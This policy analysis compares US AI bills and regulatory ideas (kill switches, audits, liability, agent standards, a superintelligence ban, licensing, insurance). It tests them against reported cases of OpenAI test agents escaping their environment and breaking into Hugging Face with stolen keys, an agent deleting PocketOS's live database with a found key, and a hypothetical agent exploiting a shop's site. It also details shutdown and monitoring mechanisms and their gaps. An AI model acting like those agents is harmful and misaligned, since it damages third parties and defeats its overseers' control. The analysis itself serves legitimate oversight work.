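| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Shutdown | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Audits, incident reports and limits on state law | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | In two House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Announced 1 October |
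| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | Announced 9 September |
| Ban on superintelligence | Prohibition | Senator Bernie Sanders (Independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Announced 3 September |

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with this Congress. Rep. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants his AI kill switch bill passed before then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, but President Trump, who would have to sign any bill, has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities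 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

Three cases, two real and one hypothetical, are useful for testing the proposals. The real ones are OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. In the hypothetical one, a student downloads an open-weight model, runs it as an agent on a home computer and tells it to collect prices from shops' websites. One shop blocks the agent, but it gets in through a flaw in the site and damages the order records, costing the shop $60,000. For each case, the questions are whether the proposal would apply, whether it would have prevented or shortened the harm, and whether it would have compensated the victim.

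### A legal duty to have an off switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to a company if the computing power used to develop its system costs more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a risky account and shut the whole system down. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days.

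A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
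- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The last of these requires no injury or damage, so it is much broader than the definitions in the state laws. After any covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict or shut down the system, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

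The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day of an ordinary violation and $20 million for each day of defying an order, which is enough to affect a company's decisions. The company that declined a $30 million safeguard would have saved only $12 million by buying it, and nine days of ordinary penalties at the maximum would equal the $18 million difference. But the bill requires only the means to stop a system, while that safeguard also included people to watch for trouble.

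The revenue test is ambiguous because the $500 million must come from "such technology", which could mean the particular system or all the company's large systems together. On the first reading, a new model would be exempt until the year after it had earned $500 million, even if it were the most capable model the company had built.

### Why the bill may miss the breach that prompted it

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Broadband Breakfast gives two reasons the bill might not cover the breach. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI had not released the main model involved.

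The testing exclusion is the more serious obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left that environment. OpenAI could reply that its test was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. A court would have to decide whether the exclusion depends on why the agents were running or on where they ended up. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the controlled environment.

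The objection about unreleased models is weaker. A company that sells even one large system is covered, and must be able to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity". The definition of covered technology depends on computing cost and does not require a release, so OpenAI's commercial models could bring its internal ones under the bill. CISA could also settle this point, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, though not the definition of a covered incident.

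Even if the bill had applied, it probably would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI could have stopped its agents on 27 June, but its staff decided not to. If OpenAI had become aware of a covered incident that day, its report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the intrusion. The bill might have shortened the clean-up, because a company that must be able to shut a model down needs to know where every copy is running. OpenAI found a stray version as late as 29 July. Hugging Face would have received no compensation, since the bill provides only for penalties.

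The bill may apply more clearly to the PocketOS case. The company was using a commercial model for ordinary work, so the testing exclusion would not apply. If deleting the database counts as pursuing an unintended goal, Anthropic might have had to report it within 15 days of finding out, though a report could not have undone the deletion, which took nine seconds. Anthropic could answer that the model was pursuing the intended goal, fixing a login problem, and that only its method was wrong. If regulators counted wrong methods too, developers would have to report thousands of ordinary mistakes, and serious cases could get lost among them.

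The student would be exempt, because the bill excludes personal, academic and non-commercial use. The company that published the model is a harder case, because it could not stop the copies. A strict shutdown rule would therefore in effect forbid a covered company to publish its weights. The bill directs CISA to consider how developers make weights available, but doesn't specify what CISA should do about it.

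### What Control Room can stop

OpenAI has already built a switch for stopping its own research jobs. Control Room, announced on 9 November, gives every job an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model first checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A researcher or a monitoring system can stop a job by withdrawing its permission, after which the software rejects the job's further requests to any model.

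News reports emphasized a 35-second shutdown. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* says that a model's output should end within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. The delay comes from stored permissions, which OpenAI uses to handle the volume of requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

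The design's two clear strengths are that it does not depend on the agent's cooperation, unlike the messages Summer Yue sent from her phone, and that it "fails closed", so no model gets permission if Control Room itself breaks down. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system, which might have helped it find July's stray version sooner.

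But Control Room needs a separate monitor to detect problems, and the monitor or a person then has to decide to act. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, a rival that skipped monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing power, so competition discourages this safeguard.

If Control Room and OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for alerts had been in place on 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped the agents' output by about 12:34 UTC, five hours before staff began stopping the runs. That would have protected some of OpenAI's passwords and keys, but it would not have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. A faster switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because nobody tried to use one.

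Control Room also cannot undo what an agent has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that a job's own code may keep running after the model stops answering. A program that an agent had installed on an outside computer could also keep running. Stopping the agent would not recover stolen data or prevent an attacker from using a leaked password. Twelve hundred agents that each acted once every ten seconds could take about 4,200 more actions in the 35 seconds after a stop order. At PocketOS, even a stop order given when the deletion began could have taken effect 26 seconds too late.

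The system's performance is also hard to judge from outside. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often the system has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. A law could add to OpenAI's voluntary switch by requiring regular drills and an outside check of the results.

### Who should hold the switch

A developer can act fastest and knows its own system best. But it loses money from the delay when it stops a run, and it may treat a warning as normal. The government does not lose sales by stopping a run, but it depends on the company to tell it what is happening. Under the Kill Switch Act, it could wait 15 days for a report before it began to consult. Of the two House bills, Lieu's gives the power to Homeland Security and Obernolte's gives it to Commerce.

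Supporters of a government switch argue that a company should not make the final decision. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who said no law guarantees that developers of the most powerful models can shut them down. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "commonsense safeguard".

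A government with this power can also use it too readily or too broadly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover. Commerce lifted the restriction later that month. Roll Call's account does not show whether the restriction prevented any harm.

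Businesses that depend on a model would bear much of the cost of a wrongful shutdown, a problem that TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also raises. Suppose 200,000 businesses each lose $500 a day when a model goes offline. Together they lose $100 million a day, which equals the bill's economic damage threshold for one kind of covered incident. The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to answer. The shutdown stays in force in the meantime, and if the Secretary does not answer, the request fails. Five days would cost these businesses $500 million, and the bill gives them no compensation.

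A shutdown may still be worth that cost. If officials think there is a one in ten chance that it will prevent $10 billion of harm, its expected benefit is $1 billion. If the chance is one in fifty, the benefit falls to $200 million and the shutdown does more harm than good. Officials would have to make this judgement quickly and with poor information, and might hesitate if the only option were to turn everything off. The bill therefore directs CISA to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These would help a hospital that relies on the model, provided the earlier version does not have the same fault.

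A shutdown power works best when somebody notices the harm while it is still going on and the system runs on computers the company controls. In the Hugging Face breach, the company controlled the computers running the models but not everything the agents had touched. A law that provided only a shutdown power would still let the company keep badly isolated test environments, give agents unnecessary access and ignore its alerts.

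### Inspectors who judge whether a safety plan is good enough

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) addresses more of those weaknesses. It uses California's computing threshold and two size classes based on figures from the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Because the revenue requirement for a "large" developer is low, the bill could apply to a well-funded company that has sold little.

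Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, as in California, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for its contents. An outside auditor would check compliance each year, as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed *independent verification organisation*, which would judge whether the framework and the company's monitoring were adequate. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit but get a bad report from the verifier. Verifiers would see unredacted records, report at least every six months and cover models used only inside the company.

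This proposal is the most likely to have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. A verifier that examined OpenAI's tests in the spring might have found that the company did not run its monitors on them and that supposedly isolated agents shared a login. But the verifier would have had to look at the right tests, and OpenAI would have had to act on the findings.

The bill also makes "loss of control" of a frontier model reportable, even if it hurts nobody or happens during testing. The deadline is 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois. The report would have been due 11 days before the intrusion began if the 72 hours had started on 27 June, when staff traced the agents' activity, or three days before if they had started on 5 July, when responders found that somebody had taken over Artifactory. OpenAI could dispute the earlier date, and perhaps both, because the bill does not define loss of control.

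The bill would also let members of the public report incidents. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. An official with reports from both OpenAI and Hugging Face might have connected them before OpenAI did on 20 July, and Hugging Face would then have learned sooner who had attacked it. But the official would have needed to read both reports within days, and the bill sets no deadline for reviewing them.

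Commerce probably would not have stopped the tests. WLRN reports that the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property losses, as in the state laws. The hijacked package manager was an early sign of the breach, but it would not obviously have met that threshold.

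The verifiers' standard also needs attention because it does not require anyone to ask who gains and who loses. The bill calls the remaining risk acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A model with $50 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster could pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion. But its customers and owners might receive most of the benefits, while people who never used it suffered most of the harm.

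The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that licensing verifiers is better than writing technical standards into law, because verifiers can update their methods as the technology changes. Verifiers would also compete with one another, but since developers hire their own, they may compete to be lenient. To counter this, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. It also provides for revoking a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

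The bill would do little in the other two cases. Anthropic might have to report the PocketOS deletion as a loss of control, but losing a database is not a catastrophe. The student has only run a frontier model, not trained one. The bill may also become less suited to open-weight models over time. As training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a dangerous model, but the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, and lowering them would require a new law.

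### A federal floor or a ceiling

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. This is *pre-emption*, in which a federal law displaces state laws. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

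A single federal rule would be simpler for companies and protect people in states with no AI law. For an incident like the Hugging Face breach, this bill is stronger than the three state laws because it applies even when no one is injured. But states could not pass stricter rules, so everyone would depend on one federal department to write strong rules and enforce them.

Trahan has since moved towards a federal floor. Her outline of 19 November would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lieu is drafting his own testing, audit and disclosure bill, also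 with a floor.

Employees might notice problems that verifiers miss. Obernolte's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu cosponsors, has been in committee since May 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. No committee has yet met to amend or approve it.

### Liability when nobody intended the break-in

The AI Agent Accountability Act targets a gap in hacking law, which usually requires that someone intended to break in. Dickinson Wright reports that companies that build agents and businesses that run them could both face civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something.

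Of the known failures, the liability proposal best fits the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so it could not blame a customer, and the victim would no longer have to prove that a person at OpenAI wanted the break-in. If the civil part lets victims sue for their losses, this is the only one of the five proposals under which Hugging Face could have recovered money. It might also have prevented the breach by giving OpenAI a reason to spend more on precautions. Liability could shorten an attack only by encouraging a company to prepare for one.

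Criminal liability is more controversial, because the law usually reserves punishment for people who knew or should have known what they were doing. A company that ignored an alert deserves more blame than one surprised by an unknown flaw. If both faced the same charge, companies would have less reason to respond well to warnings. A narrower offence could require proof that managers knew their agents were breaking in, or recklessly ignored signs of it.

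The bill would probably not help PocketOS. The agent used a key it found in PocketOS's own files to delete PocketOS's own data, which most people would not call hacking. It harmed the car rental firms but never entered their systems. The student's agent did break in, so the bill could apply if it covers private individuals as well as businesses. Even then, the shop could win its $60,000 in court but collect very little from the student.

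Victims also need to be able to trace an agent to its developer, or a court can't make the developer pay. In May 2026 an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public software library, to suspend new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating.

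### Standards for the businesses that run agents

The Stop Rogue AI Act could make agents easier to trace. WLRN reports that the act would have NIST develop ways for organisations to discover and control agents. The guidelines would cover tracking agents, verifying who built them, monitoring what they do and deciding which uses to allow.

It is the only one of the five aimed mainly at how organisations manage agents, so it is the most relevant to PocketOS. If PocketOS had listed every agent and everything each could reach, it might have noticed that a key in its files could delete its live database. But the company would have had to read and apply the guidelines, and small firms have little time for either. Larger companies might write the standards into their contracts. The car rental firms, for example, could require PocketOS to follow them.

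Identity checks would have been less useful against OpenAI's agents in July, because an agent that breaks in with stolen keys does not identify itself honestly. A register of agents might still have helped investigators afterwards, if the agents' traffic had carried marks they could not remove. But a student running a model at home would have no reason to register.

### A ban on superintelligence

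Sanders and Casar propose permanently banning companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to WLRN, their summary defines it as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or are capable enough to dominate humans, including by overthrowing the US government.

The first half of this definition is hard to apply. AI systems already exceed nearly everyone at some mathematics and hacking tasks but fail at others that people find easy. The ban could cover products already on sale if matching people at some tasks is enough, but requiring a system to match people at everything could keep a very dangerous one legal because it was bad at something irrelevant. A developer may also not know what a model can do until it is trained, so a workable ban would need a limit that inspectors could check beforehand, such as a cap on computing power.

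The ban would probably not have applied to any of the three cases. OpenAI's agents did not need to outperform people at everything to break into Hugging Face, and the PocketOS deletion took only one misused key. The proposal targets permanent loss of control, where no other remedy would work. Lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction, and a shutdown order would be useless against a system that people could no longer stop. Anyone who considers that outcome likely has good reason to prefer a ban to a fine. But a permanent ban would also give up whatever good such systems might do, which matters more if loss of control is unlikely, and an American law would not bind developers elsewhere.

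### Licensing and compulsory insurance

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discusses licences for frontier models as one way to enforce safety standards. Under such a system, a developer would need approval before training or releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act licenses the verifiers, but a large developer only has to register and pay a fee.

A licence requires the developer to show that its precautions are adequate before anyone gets hurt. It could have prevented the breach of Hugging Face if it had covered internal tests as well as releases, and if inspectors had checked how OpenAI isolated its agents. Licensing delays every developer, including careful ones, and large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than new rivals. A licence for Anthropic's model would not have changed the key at PocketOS, and revoking a developer's licence would not take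 its open-weight model away from the student.

*Compulsory insurance* would work through prices. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, combines insurance requirements with strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove carelessness. In the earlier example, a safeguard would cut a company's expected harm from $80 million a year to $20 million. If the company were liable for all of that harm and had to insure against it, an insurer that priced the risk accurately would lower its premium by about $60 million. The company would then save money by paying $30 million for the safeguard.

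The insurer would have to tell a careful company from a careless one, but AI developers have a short record of accidents, much of it discovered late. One faulty model could also harm thousands of businesses at once, as in the example of the 20,000 bakeries, whereas a motor insurer can expect that its customers will not all crash on the same day. Insurers would probably limit what they pay. For the largest disasters, Weil proposes *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's loss. A court would impose them after a smaller accident that could have been much worse, so that the company pays for the risk it took while the money can still be collected.

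Insurance is the best of these proposals for compensating victims. It could have paid Hugging Face, and it could have paid the car rental firms for their 30 hours without records if the law made somebody liable for that loss. It would help the shop only if the student had bought a policy. Police can use a number plate to check whether a car is insured, but they have no similar way to check an agent on a home computer. The *AI Liability Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends further work on combining approaches to liability.

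### The three cases side by side

The verdicts in the table assume that each proposal had been in force at the time and that the company followed it.

| Proposal | Hugging Face breach | PocketOS deletion | Student with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Application disputed; might have shortened the clean-up; no compensation | Perhaps a report to the government; no effect on the harm; no compensation | Exempt |
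| FRONTIER Act | Applies; might have prevented or shortened it; no direct compensation | Perhaps a report to the government; little other effect | Does not apply |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Applies; might have deterred it; possible compensation | Probably does not apply | Unclear; the student could pay little |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Might have helped to trace the agents; no compensation | Might have prevented it; no compensation | Little practical effect |
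| Ban on superintelligence | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Licences for developers | Might have prevented it, if they covered internal tests; no compensation | Little effect | Little effect once the weights are public |
| Compulsory insurance | Might have deterred it; compensation | Might have deterred it; compensation if somebody was liable | Compensation only if the student had a policy |

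The proposals are strongest on the Hugging Face breach, where one large company built the agents, ran them and could have stopped them. They are weaker on the PocketOS case because several companies each controlled part of what went wrong. None of the five bills clearly requires a cloud host like Railway to delay a deletion or to offer access keys with narrower permissions.

Nearly all the proposals fail in the case of the student's agent because they depend on a company large enough to regulate or rich enough to sue, and the student is neither. The shop would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and its own backups and insurance.
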